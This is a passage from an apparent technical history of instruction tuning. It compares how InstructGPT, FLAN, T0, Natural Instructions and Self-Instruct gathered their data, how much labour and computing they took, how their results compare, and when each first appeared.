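| Getting ideas | "indie movie ideas:", followed by two sample ideas | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
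| Simplifying a text | A passage, then "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:" | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:", then the passage |
| Looking up a fact | Several questions with answers, then a new question and "A:" | "Who built the statue of liberty?" |

OpenAI could expect customers to send instructions once it had a model that followed them, but it needed instructions to train that model. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves, in three forms:

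- **Plain prompts** could ask for anything, as long as the tasks were varied.
- **Few-shot prompts** had an instruction and several solved cases. For example, the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" came with tweets marked positive or negative.
- **User-based prompts** followed the uses that people had described when applying for access to the API. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first reduced the applications to vague descriptions of tasks.

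OpenAI trained a model on the resulting demonstrations alone and released it in early 2021 on the Playground, a web page where customers can try out models. OpenAI displayed a message warning users that it might train future models on their prompts. From then on, most new prompts came from these users. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per organization, and took personal information out of the training set. It did not use prompts from customers' finished products.

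The first instruction-tuned model helped collect the data for its successors, something FLAN and T0 could not do. However, the users came disproportionately from OpenAI's own networks, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its employees.

### From prompt to training example

One labeler-written prompt defines the word "serendipity" and ends with "Use the word in a sentence." The demonstration is "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity."

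In the supervised fine-tuning loss given earlier, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the demonstration, so training makes the demonstration a more probable response to the prompt.

Untuned GPT-3 answered this prompt with three more definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same instruction, much as it had continued the moon-landing request with similar requests. After all three training stages, InstructGPT gave its own definition and then a long sentence about a woman named Lori who finds the perfect job by chance. This response followed the instruction but was much longer than the labeler's.

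A few-shot prompt produces several training examples. If a labeler supplies five tweets with their sentiments, OpenAI can make five examples, each with four labeled tweets in the prompt and the remaining tweet's sentiment as the target. OpenAI also drew different sets of solved examples for the same instruction. The number of training prompts is therefore larger than the number of separate tasks that labelers thought of.

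Some prompts contained no instruction, only the opening of a story or a few examples to imitate. Labelers had to infer what the writer wanted, and skipped prompts that were too unclear. While producing the training data, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, judges put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so their standard differed somewhat from the one labelers had used to write the demonstrations.

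The demonstrations also contained mistakes. For one prompt, the labeler had to identify a positive and a negative trend in a news report on unemployment. The labeler wrote that weekly claims had risen from 860,000, but the earlier figure in the report was 866,000.

### About 13,000 prompts

The supervised stage used far fewer customer prompts than the later ones:

| Training data | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
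|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's announcement describes the demonstrations as answers to customers' prompts, which is true of only the other 11%.

Labeler-written prompts have a median length of 324 tokens and their demonstrations 18, while customer prompts have a median length of 67 tokens and their demonstrations 39. Few-shot prompts probably make up much of the labelers' share, since they contain solved examples that make them long, and their answers are often a word or two.

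Estimated from their average lengths, the demonstrations contain about 620,000 tokens, including those set aside for validation. Their prompts bring the total to about 6.5 million. FLAN's training covered 246 million tokens, although OpenAI trained on its smaller set many times.

### Training past the lowest loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised models for 16 epochs, or passes over the data. The 175-billion-parameter model processed eight examples at a time, so its training took about 25,000 updates.

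In InstructGPT's supervised stage, the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one epoch, a sign that the model was fitting its training examples too closely. Developers often stop training at that point, but the researchers continued because further training improved both the scores the reward model gave and the labelers' ratings. They used the reward model's score to choose which version to keep.

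The loss is probably a poor guide here because it depends on the exact words one labeler chose. Suppose a response could begin equally well with any of six words. A model that gives each a probability of about 0.17 has a loss of 1.8 on the first token, whichever word the labeler used. After more training, the model may strongly favour one of the six and give the labeler's word a probability of only 0.01, which raises the loss to 4.6. The model can still write a good response, even though it predicts the labeler's word less well.

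The SFT baseline depended on human preferences as well as demonstrations, because the version used was chosen by its score from a reward model trained on labelers' rankings.

OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a separate supervised model rather than this 16-epoch one. It trained that model for two epochs, with 10% pre-training text mixed in, because this helped PPO. Comparisons between "SFT" and "InstructGPT" therefore involve two separately trained models that share a supervised method and demonstrations, rather than one model before and after RLHF.

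### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0 data

To compare demonstrations with academic datasets, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on demonstrations, FLAN and T0++. FLAN had 1.2 million examples. T0++ had 96 million, from which they took a random subset of about a million. They tried two training set-ups for each academic dataset and kept the model with the highest reward-model score on InstructGPT's validation prompts. Both of the models they kept were trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of prompts in the SFT set.

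Labelers then compared responses to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the model tuned on FLAN data to the SFT model 29.8% of the time, and the one tuned on T0 data 26.8%. The paper calls these models "slightly worse" than SFT, which seems too mild for models that lost at least 70% of comparisons. Labelers preferred the full InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%.

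The researchers' main explanation is that academic datasets cover the wrong mix of tasks. Labelers sorted the prompts in the reward model's data, which came mostly from customers, by use:

| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook advert aimed at parents |
| Questions without a source text | 12.4% | Ask who the indigenous people of New Zealand are |
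| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a customer's complaints |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 |
| Questions about a source text | 2.6% | Give the moral of a short story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |
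| Other | 3.5% | Continue an unfinished sentence |

Generation and brainstorming make up 57% of the prompts. Classification and both kinds of question answering make up only about 18%, but they dominate public datasets because a program can easily score the answers. Ouyang and colleagues add that such datasets rarely contain as wide a range of inputs as real users send.

Only 1,430 of the SFT prompts came from customers, so seeing customers' own requests cannot explain much of the SFT model's lead. The form of the answers may have mattered as well as the mix of tasks. For example, a model trained on T0's bare answers could give a correct reply that seems curt to someone looking for a helpful assistant.

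### How fair was the comparison?

This test is useful mainly because its models share a base model. FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT were built on different pre-trained models, so their published scores are hard to compare. The test was also reasonably fair to the academic data. The reward-model score had levelled off after about 400,000 of FLAN's examples, so more training would probably not have helped. OpenAI also selected versions by that score, which should have favoured the ones best suited to InstructGPT's prompts.

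The test used prompts that customers had sent to earlier InstructGPT models, and customers tend to learn what a model responds to. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison with GPT-3 on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results, but they reported the comparison with models trained on FLAN and T0 data only on InstructGPT prompts.

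The judges belonged to the team that had written the demonstrations and ranked the outputs used in training. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned one team's tastes. But OpenAI recruited both groups through the same companies, and neither had written the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what the customers wanted.

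The ranking looks different on the academic benchmarks used to test FLAN and T0. On RTE, a natural language inference dataset, the SFT model scored 57.0% zero-shot and InstructGPT 66.8%. FLAN had scored 78.3% and T0 81.2%, both without training on that kind of task. The comparison is rough because the base models and prompts differ, but it suggests that each kind of data prepares a model best for tests that resemble it. The InstructGPT paper recommends combining the two kinds of data.

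InstructGPT's main test is also weak evidence of performance on unseen tasks in FLAN's sense. OpenAI split its data by organization, so the test prompts came from new customers, but they may well have asked for the same kinds of story or advert as customers in the training data. The evidence for wider generalization consists of selected examples. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and write a story in French, although code and languages other than English were rare in its fine-tuning data. When asked for a similar story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English.

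### The gain from demonstrations and the gain from RLHF

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, a figure that reflects the combined effect of all three training stages. They preferred it to the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons, so RLHF improved considerably on training with demonstrations alone.

The supervised stage seems to have contributed a gain of similar size. The models tuned on FLAN and T0 data got better ratings than plain GPT-3 but still beat SFT less than 30% of the time. Plain GPT-3 would presumably have done no better, so labelers would have preferred SFT to GPT-3 in at least 70% of comparisons. This inference is rough because it combines ratings with direct preferences, which do not always agree. For example, SFT ranked above GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt overall, yet labelers preferred InstructGPT to the prompted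 GPT-3 71% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred InstructGPT to SFT.

Automatic tests show more clearly what each stage changed. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its prompts included six example questions with answers, while the other tests were zero-shot.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pre-training text | InstructGPT |
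|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA by 23 points, but it raised the share that were both true and informative by only two. Most of the additional true answers therefore told the user little. With RLHF, nearly all the true answers were also informative. These scores come from automatic graders, which overstated the gains from PPO, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Human graders found a smaller but still significant improvement.

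The losses also come from different stages of training. The paper discusses them as a side effect of RLHF, which fits translation, where the score fell by 2 BLEU after supervised fine-tuning and by almost 15 with RLHF. Adding pre-training text recovered most of that loss. On DROP, however, the SFT model already showed most of the zero-shot loss. With solved examples in the prompt, it did as well as GPT-3 on DROP, so it had probably not lost the underlying ability.

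These comparisons don't show that rankings are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. The supervised stage used 1,430 customer prompts, while the two stages of RLHF used more than 57,000, though the same prompt may appear in both. Some of InstructGPT's advantage on customer prompts could come from training on more of them. A fair test would spend the same amount of labelers' time on more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted such a baseline for summaries but found it too expensive.

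In their summarization experiments, labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. But models trained with feedback also wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. The InstructGPT paper does not correct for length, although the serendipity example suggests that length could matter there too.

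Researchers at Anthropic were studying the same question. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues, who describe the paper as concurrent work, adopted these criteria. Instead of collecting thousands of demonstrations, the Anthropic team placed 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. They also trained the effect of this prompt into the model by minimizing

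$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. The loss measures how far the trained model's probabilities without the prompt are from the original model's probabilities with it. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the trained one about 53% of the time, so training preserved most of the prompt's benefit. The paper does not compare this method with training on a large set of demonstrations, but OpenAI's labelers rated the SFT model above GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

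Askell and colleagues at Anthropic also compared imitation, the method used in supervised fine-tuning, with learning from preferences. They measured how accurately models trained each way could recognize better answers. Learning from preferences helped greatly when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as with summaries, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. These results suggest that RLHF should help most with adverts, stories and lists of ideas, the kinds of request that made up over half of OpenAI's customer prompts. However, the experiments tested only whether models could recognize good answers, and the team did not use its preference models to train an assistant in this paper.

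## Human labour and cost of the datasets

Google researchers wrote about 5,000 words of instructions for FLAN, while contractors wrote roughly 470,000 words of demonstrations for InstructGPT. Most of the difference arose because FLAN added templates to inputs and answers that other people had already produced, whereas OpenAI had no answers to its prompts and had to pay people to write them.

The table estimates how much text people wrote for each dataset. For the first four, the estimate is the number of instructions multiplied by the average length given in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). For InstructGPT, the lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report in tokens are converted to words at about three words to four tokens.

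| Dataset | Writers | What they wrote | Average length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | The research team | 620 templates | 8 words | 5,000 words |
| Natural Instructions | The research team, adapting older text | 61 instructions | 134 words | 8,200 words |
| T0's prompt collection | 36 contributors | 2,073 prompts | 25 words | 51,000 words |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 88 contributors | 1,616 instructions | 57 words | 91,000 words |
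| InstructGPT, supervised stage | About 40 contractors | 14,378 demonstrations | 32 words | 470,000 words |

These totals leave out both the worked examples in the instructions and the prompts that OpenAI's labelers wrote. The InstructGPT total may count some answers more than once, because OpenAI built several training examples from a single few-shot prompt.

### Inherited labour

One template can turn every record in a dataset into a training example, while a demonstration usually provides only one example. OpenAI counted 1.2 million training examples in FLAN's data, or about 1,900 per template.

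FLAN reused labels that earlier projects had paid for. Natural Instructions reused even more, taking both written guidance and answers from its source datasets.

OpenAI got some of its material free too. The customer prompts for the reinforcement learning stage needed neither demonstrations nor rankings.

### Hours per task in Natural Instructions

Natural Instructions is the only one of these datasets with published working times. Mishra and colleagues estimated how long each step took per task:

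| Step | Time per task |
|---|---|
| Find a dataset and contact its creators | 20–30 minutes |
| Read the guidance for crowdworkers | 10–15 minutes |
| Sort the text into the standard fields | 30–45 minutes |
| Clarify the text and cut repetition | 2–3 hours |
| Add missing negative examples and explanations | 1–2 hours |
| Extract inputs and answers from the raw data | 0.5–24 hours |
| Inspect the result | 0.25–2 hours |

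The rows add up to between 4.75 and 32.5 hours. The paper itself gives 5 to 34 hours in one place and 6 to 34 in another. With the wider of these ranges, the total for 61 tasks is between

$$61 \times 5 = 305 \quad \text{and} \quad 61 \times 34 = 2{,}074 \text{ hours}$$

At 40 hours a week, that is between eight weeks and a year of work for one person. The true figure is probably well inside the range, because the limits assume that every task was as quick or as slow as possible. Some steps may also have covered several tasks at once. For example, MC-TACO supplied 19 of the tasks, and its creators presumably did not need a separate introduction for each.

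Most of the uncertainty comes from extracting the data, which could take half an hour or a whole day. Without that step, the total falls to about 260 to 520 hours. FLAN and T0 avoided much of the extraction work by using datasets already in standard software libraries.

### Volunteers and students

The 36 contributors to T0's collection wrote an average of 58 prompts each. Co-authorship required writing prompts for at least three datasets, or about 35 prompts. Sanh and colleagues mention no payment, but they include employees of companies such as IBM and SAP, and some contributors may have written prompts during paid hours.

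Super-NaturalInstructions extended Natural Instructions from 61 tasks to 1,616, covering 76 types of task and 55 languages. Its 88 contributors were researchers and practitioners who answered a public call, and students at Arizona State University who added tasks for a class project. They drew on public datasets and intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects. They also invented simple tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters.

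Wang, Mishra and colleagues simplified the instruction format to make collection easier, merging the definition with the warnings and dropping the separate title and one-line prompt. Checking the tasks still took a lot of work. A program first checked for problems such as duplicate examples, then one or two other contributors reviewed the instructions, which typically took four to six rounds over several days. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then commented on each English task, for about 3,100 sets of comments in total.

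At the rate for Natural Instructions, the 1,616 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions would have taken 8,000 to 55,000 hours, or roughly 4 to 26 years of full-time work. The real total was probably towards the lower end or below it, because the format was simpler and contributors used ready-made datasets. The paper has 40 authors, so at least 48 of the 88 contributors were not listed as authors.

The researchers used the collection to train Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model based on T5. On 119 unseen English tasks, it beat a version of InstructGPT 16 times its size by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. But the test tasks came from the same collection, and their instructions had the same format as those in the training data. On MMLU, T0's much smaller set of tasks produced better results.

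### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired its labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It kept the team to about 40 people, who worked on the project full-time, because a small group made close communication easier. New labelers went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

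Candidates first had to pass a screening test. They judged which texts were sensitive and which responses were best, and OpenAI compared their judgements with those of its researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and researchers rated these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The approximate cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average rating of 6 for the written answers.

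Labelers wrote 14,378 demonstrations and ranked responses to 51,094 prompts, including the data set aside for validation. If the work were split evenly among 40 people, each would have written about 360 demonstrations and done about 1,280 rankings. Every ranking covered at least four responses, so the labelers had to read more than 200,000 responses for the reward model alone.

Ranking several responses together made better use of this time, because a ranking of $K$ responses without ties produces $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. OpenAI still had only one labeler judge most comparisons, to save money.

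### What people were paid

None of the papers behind these five datasets gives an hourly wage or a total labour budget. Ouyang and colleagues come closest, stating that data collection and computing for InstructGPT, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

OpenAI asked its labelers about their pay in a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of the 19 who responded, 17 agreed that they were paid fairly and two were neutral. But fewer than half of the team responded, and dissatisfied labelers may have been less likely to do so. Filipino and Bangladeshi labelers each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, so the same wage could have been worth much more to some labelers than to others.

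For Super-NaturalInstructions, the form shown to Mechanical Turk workers offered bonuses for constructive feedback but did not state an amount.

### Computing for fine-tuning

All of these models needed far less computing for tuning than for pre-training. For models trained on Google's TPU chips, the table gives computing in core-hours, where a core-hour is one core running for one hour. OpenAI measured its training in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

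| Tuning run | Tuning | Pre-training | Tuning relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 7,680 core-hours (60 hours on 128 cores) | 451 megawatt-hours of electricity | Under 2% of the training steps |
| T0 | 13,824 core-hours (27 hours on 512 cores) | 540,672 core-hours | 2.6% |
| Tk-Instruct | 1,024 core-hours (4 hours on 256 cores) | About the same as for T0 | 0.2% |
| InstructGPT, supervised stage | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 0.13% |
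| InstructGPT, RLHF | 60 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |

T0 took more core-hours to tune than the much larger FLAN because its developers trained it on far more tokens. The pre-training figure for T0 covers the original T5 but not the extra training that produced T5+LM, so 2.6% is slightly too high.

All the T0 experiments together took 270 hours on the same hardware, ten times as long as a single run, and used about a quarter as much computing as T5's pre-training. Sanh and colleagues estimate that the experiments emitted 8.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 46.7 tonnes for T5. The FLAN research also took several times the computing of a single run, because Wei and colleagues tuned a separate model for each held-out cluster.

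Sanh and colleagues expected that dozens of organizations worldwide could repeat their work, with money as the main barrier. InstructGPT's RLHF stage used 12 times as much computing as its supervised stage, but the two together used less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pre-training.

### Instructions written by a model

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, replaced most of the human writing with text from GPT-3. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example. The rest of the process was largely automatic:

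1. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two from GPT-3's own earlier output, and had it write new ones.
2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and others.
3. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input and then an answer. For classification, it wrote the possible labels first and then an input to match each one. Otherwise it tended to favour one label, for example by writing mostly correct sentences for a task about finding grammatical errors.
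4. The program discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones or that mentioned things like images, which the model could not process.

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, or about 300 instructions for each one written by a person. OpenAI charged about $600 for generating the data, or about 0.7 cents per example, and $338 for fine-tuning GPT-3 on it.

Many of the examples were wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of cases, which raises the cost to about 1.3 cents per fully valid example. The researchers still trained on all the examples, because most of the faulty ones were partly correct or in the right format.

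The results were surprisingly good for the price. Wang, Kordi and colleagues compared several models on the 119 English test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 examples of T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own instructions | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
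| GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |

The InstructGPT version in this table, text-davinci-001, is a suitable comparison because the researchers say it was made by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. GPT-3 tuned on its own output came within a point of text-davinci-001. In a separate test on new instructions written by experts, human judges found a gap of about five percentage points between the two models.

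The model probably learned less about the tasks than the 33-point gain over untuned GPT-3 suggests. Untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have, so some of the improvement may come from ending the answer in the right place, as with BART in the Natural Instructions experiments.

Model-written instructions had become even cheaper by 2025. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) changed the filtering step to discard fewer usable instructions. It needed 36% fewer requests to OpenAI's service than Self-Instruct to collect 10,000 instructions, which cut the cost by a factor of 1.6. Its model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, cost $1.50 per million tokens. If each instruction took 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, 10,000 instructions would cost $15, compared with about $114 at the original Self-Instruct rate.

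OpenAI had already tuned GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so data from it builds on earlier human work, unlike data from the raw GPT-3. The price of this data also excludes paying people to check it. That price is therefore a poor guide to what developers pay in 2026 for demonstrations by specialists or for data from much stronger models.

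## Dates of each step and the time between them

OpenAI gave customers access to an instruction-following version of GPT-3 in January 2021, more than seven months before Google's FLAN paper appeared. OpenAI did not post its own paper on the method to the preprint server arXiv until March 2022, six months after the FLAN paper.

The table lists the main steps by the date a paper or model first became public. It gives only the month for the earlier steps, because a few days make little difference over such long gaps.

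| Step | Date | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| decaNLP | June 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 months |
| T5 | October 2019 | 8 months |
| UnifiedQA and GPT-3 | May 2020 | 7 months |
| Turking Test | October 2020 | 5 months |
| ZEST | November 2020 | 1 month |
| OpenAI's first instruct model | January 2021 | 2 months |
| Meta-tuning and *CrossFit* | April 2021 | 3 months |
| Natural Instructions | 18 April 2021 | Same month |
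| FLAN | 3 September 2021 | 138 days |
| T0 | 15 October 2021 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT | 27 January 2022 | 104 days |
| InstructGPT paper on arXiv | 4 March 2022 | 36 days |

The sequence took three years and nine months. Natural Instructions came out almost three years after decaNLP, and FLAN, T0 and the InstructGPT announcement followed within the next 284 days.

These intervals do not measure how long each project took. The research for FLAN and T0 overlapped, for example, even though the papers were submitted 42 days apart. The arXiv dates are submission dates, and papers usually appear on the site a little later. The T0 paper was submitted on a Friday, so most readers probably could not see it until the following week.

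### When OpenAI first offered an instruct model

The best evidence for when InstructGPT was first released is a footnote in OpenAI's announcement of 27 January 2022. There OpenAI says it collected customer prompts through an earlier version "deployed in January 2021", without giving the day. In the main text, OpenAI writes that the models had been in beta for more than a year. Taken literally, this means they were released by 27 January 2021.

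Ouyang and colleagues state that the early Playground models were trained only on demonstrations, so customers very likely had such a model in January 2021.

If the release fell between 1 and 27 January, it came 81 to 107 days before the Natural Instructions preprint, 219 to 245 days before FLAN and 261 to 287 days before T0. The order is therefore the same for any date in that range.

The January date comes from OpenAI itself, in a footnote written a year later about where its data came from. Outside evidence confirms only that the product existed by the autumn of 2021. The first version of the FLAN paper mentions OpenAI's "Instruct Series" in September, and Sanh and colleagues link to its documentation in October. Still, OpenAI had little reason to get the date wrong in such a footnote.

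The methods were thus not invented in the order their preprints appeared. OpenAI was still not the first to train a model on written instructions, because Weller and colleagues had published ZEST two months earlier and decaNLP had used questions as instructions in 2018. OpenAI was probably the first to offer customers a very large model tuned on a wide range of requests. Outsiders could try the model, but they could not tell what its training had contributed because OpenAI had not published a test on unseen tasks.

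The January 2021 model was different from the one OpenAI announced a year later. The models that became the default in January 2022 also differed from those in the paper. OpenAI said they used the same human feedback data but a "slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

### Four projects on three clocks

| Project | What outsiders could first use | First preprint | Conference |
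|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's instruct models | A model, January 2021 | 4 March 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Natural Instructions | A dataset, April 2021 | 18 April 2021 | May 2022 |
| FLAN | Code for the training data, by 6 October 2021 | 3 September 2021 | April 2022 |
| T0 | A model and its prompts, October 2021 | 15 October 2021 | April 2022 |

Of Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first in use but the last to appear as a preprint. Natural Instructions was the first preprint, but it appeared at a conference a month after FLAN and T0 had appeared together at another. InstructGPT followed at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, more than a year and a half after customers started using its first version.

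The preprint date is the right one for questions of influence, because it shows when other researchers could learn how a method worked. The date of first use shows when an organization had the method working. Conference dates mostly reflect submission deadlines and review schedules, so they are poor evidence of when a method was working or when others could learn about it.

Even "first use" can be hard to date. Wei and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the code for loading FLAN's training data was public, but a reader on a Google developer forum found it missing. Someone later added that it was available. Bosma and Wei announced the code on 6 October, 33 days after the preprint. They did not announce a release of the 137-billion-parameter model, so other researchers could rebuild the data but not test FLAN itself. T0 was easier to examine because its developers released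 the models, the prompts and the prompt-writing tool with the paper.

The InstructGPT paper may have been available before its arXiv date. OpenAI thanked the paper's co-authors in its announcement on 27 January 2022, so a draft must have existed by then, and the final version of the FLAN paper cites a copy on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI posted that copy with the announcement, researchers could read the details 36 days before the paper appeared on arXiv.

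The start of work would be the most useful date for judging how long each step took, but it is also the least well documented:

- **OpenAI** had to collect demonstrations and train a model before January 2021, so it almost certainly began in 2020.
- **FLAN** started with an idea of Maarten Bosma's, according to the paper's list of contributions, which gives no date. Google had the base model by August 2021, when Bosma and other researchers at the company published a paper on using it to write programs.
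- **T0** came out of the BigScience workshop, whose volunteers began work in May 2021. The prompt-writing group may have started later.
- **Natural Instructions** was partly an internship project, since Swaroop Mishra worked on it as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI. The estimated 305 to 2,074 hours of labour on its tasks suggest that the work took at least a couple of months, unless several people shared it.

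### What the version histories show

Researchers can revise a paper on arXiv, and the revised version keeps the original submission date. Someone who reads only the latest version can therefore misjudge what the researchers knew on that date.

When Wei and colleagues first posted FLAN in September 2021, they knew of OpenAI's Instruct Series only as a product without a paper. Their final version instead discusses T0 and the InstructGPT paper, neither of which existed at the time of that first posting. A reader could wrongly conclude from these references that FLAN had built on both.

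Some of FLAN's numbers changed too. By 6 October, Bosma and Wei were giving the corrected count of 20 wins over zero-shot GPT-3, up from 19. The reported size of the pre-training data fell from 2.81 trillion tokens to 2.49 trillion. Neither correction affects the main argument, but anyone quoting the paper should check which version a figure comes from.

Sanh and colleagues revised the T0 paper twice, on 13 December 2021 and 17 March 2022. The prompt collection grew from 1,939 prompts for 171 datasets to 2,073 prompts for 177. The experiment on prompt variety at first compared only one prompt per dataset with all the available prompts, and they later added a version with an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset.

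The dataset paper by Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, first titled *Natural-Instructions* (2021), reported about 600,000 examples, compared with 193,000 in the 2022 version. That version describes FLAN and PromptSource as concurrent work, although the Natural Instructions preprint appeared 138 days before FLAN's. PromptSource had been public since at least October 2021, and its paper followed in February 2022, ten months after the Natural Instructions preprint.

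"Concurrent" is reasonable if it means that Mishra and colleagues did not build on those projects, but it could mislead readers into thinking that all three appeared at the same time. Sanh and colleagues also used the word for FLAN, where it is more accurate because the gap was 42 days.

### Parallel papers in late 2021

Other groups were also training on large collections of tasks. The *'instruct-tuning LLMs' directory*, a bibliography in date order, lists two such papers directly after T0.

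*MetaICL*, by Min, Lewis and colleagues, appeared later in October 2021. It trained a model on many tasks, with several worked examples in each prompt, to make it better at learning new tasks from examples. It mainly addressed few-shot prompting, whereas FLAN and T0 mainly addressed zero-shot instructions.

*ExT5*, by Aribandi and colleagues, followed in November. It added many labelled tasks to T5's pre-training instead of using them in a separate later stage. The aim was a better starting point for fine-tuning, so it was closer to the original T5 experiments than to FLAN.

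In January 2022, the month of OpenAI's announcement, *ZeroPrompt* scaled multitask training with prompts to 1,000 tasks. Several groups were evidently pursuing the same idea by then, so instruction tuning would probably have spread even if any one of these papers had not been written.

### Who knew of whose work

A citation shows that researchers knew of a paper by the time they posted their own, but not that it influenced their design, because researchers often add references after finishing the experiments. The table therefore separates citations from closer links, such as a shared model or co-author. For Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0, it uses the first version of each paper.

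| Work | Related work it mentions | Closer links |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Turking Test, ZEST | Inspiration from the Turking Test; two co-authors of UnifiedQA |
| FLAN | decaNLP, Turking Test, meta-tuning, Natural Instructions, *CrossFit*, OpenAI's Instruct Series | T5's mixing formula; help from two co-authors of T5 |
| T0 | decaNLP, UnifiedQA, meta-tuning, Natural Instructions, *CrossFit*, FLAN, OpenAI's Instruct Series | A base model derived from T5; T5's first author; early discussions with Ruiqi Zhong |
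| InstructGPT | UnifiedQA, Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0, *ExT5* | The method and several co-authors of OpenAI's summarization work |

The Turking Test's effect on Natural Instructions is the clearest case of direct influence. Mishra and colleagues write that it inspired them to use instructions written for crowdworkers, and they call their positive result a "pleasant surprise" after Efrat and Levy's failure with GPT-2. Daniel Khashabi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi had previously worked on UnifiedQA, so Natural Instructions also continued earlier research on a common format.

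The influence of Natural Instructions on FLAN is harder to judge. Google's researchers cited it and posted their own paper 138 days after it appeared. That was enough time to change their experiments, but FLAN took little from its design, using short templates instead of long guidance, and the researchers may already have had the idea by April. The meta-tuning paper's influence on FLAN is similarly unclear. Its influence on T0 is clearer, since Sanh and colleagues thank its first author for discussions early in their project.

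T0 was very unlikely to be a response to FLAN. If the BigScience volunteers had started after seeing the FLAN paper, they would have had 42 days to build a prompt-writing tool, recruit contributors, review 1,939 prompts (about 46 a day), train the models and write the paper. Both teams used T5's formula for mixing datasets, which is to be expected because both started from T5, but they set different limits. FLAN gave a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000. T0 counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of prompts, or 50,000 for a dataset with ten prompts.

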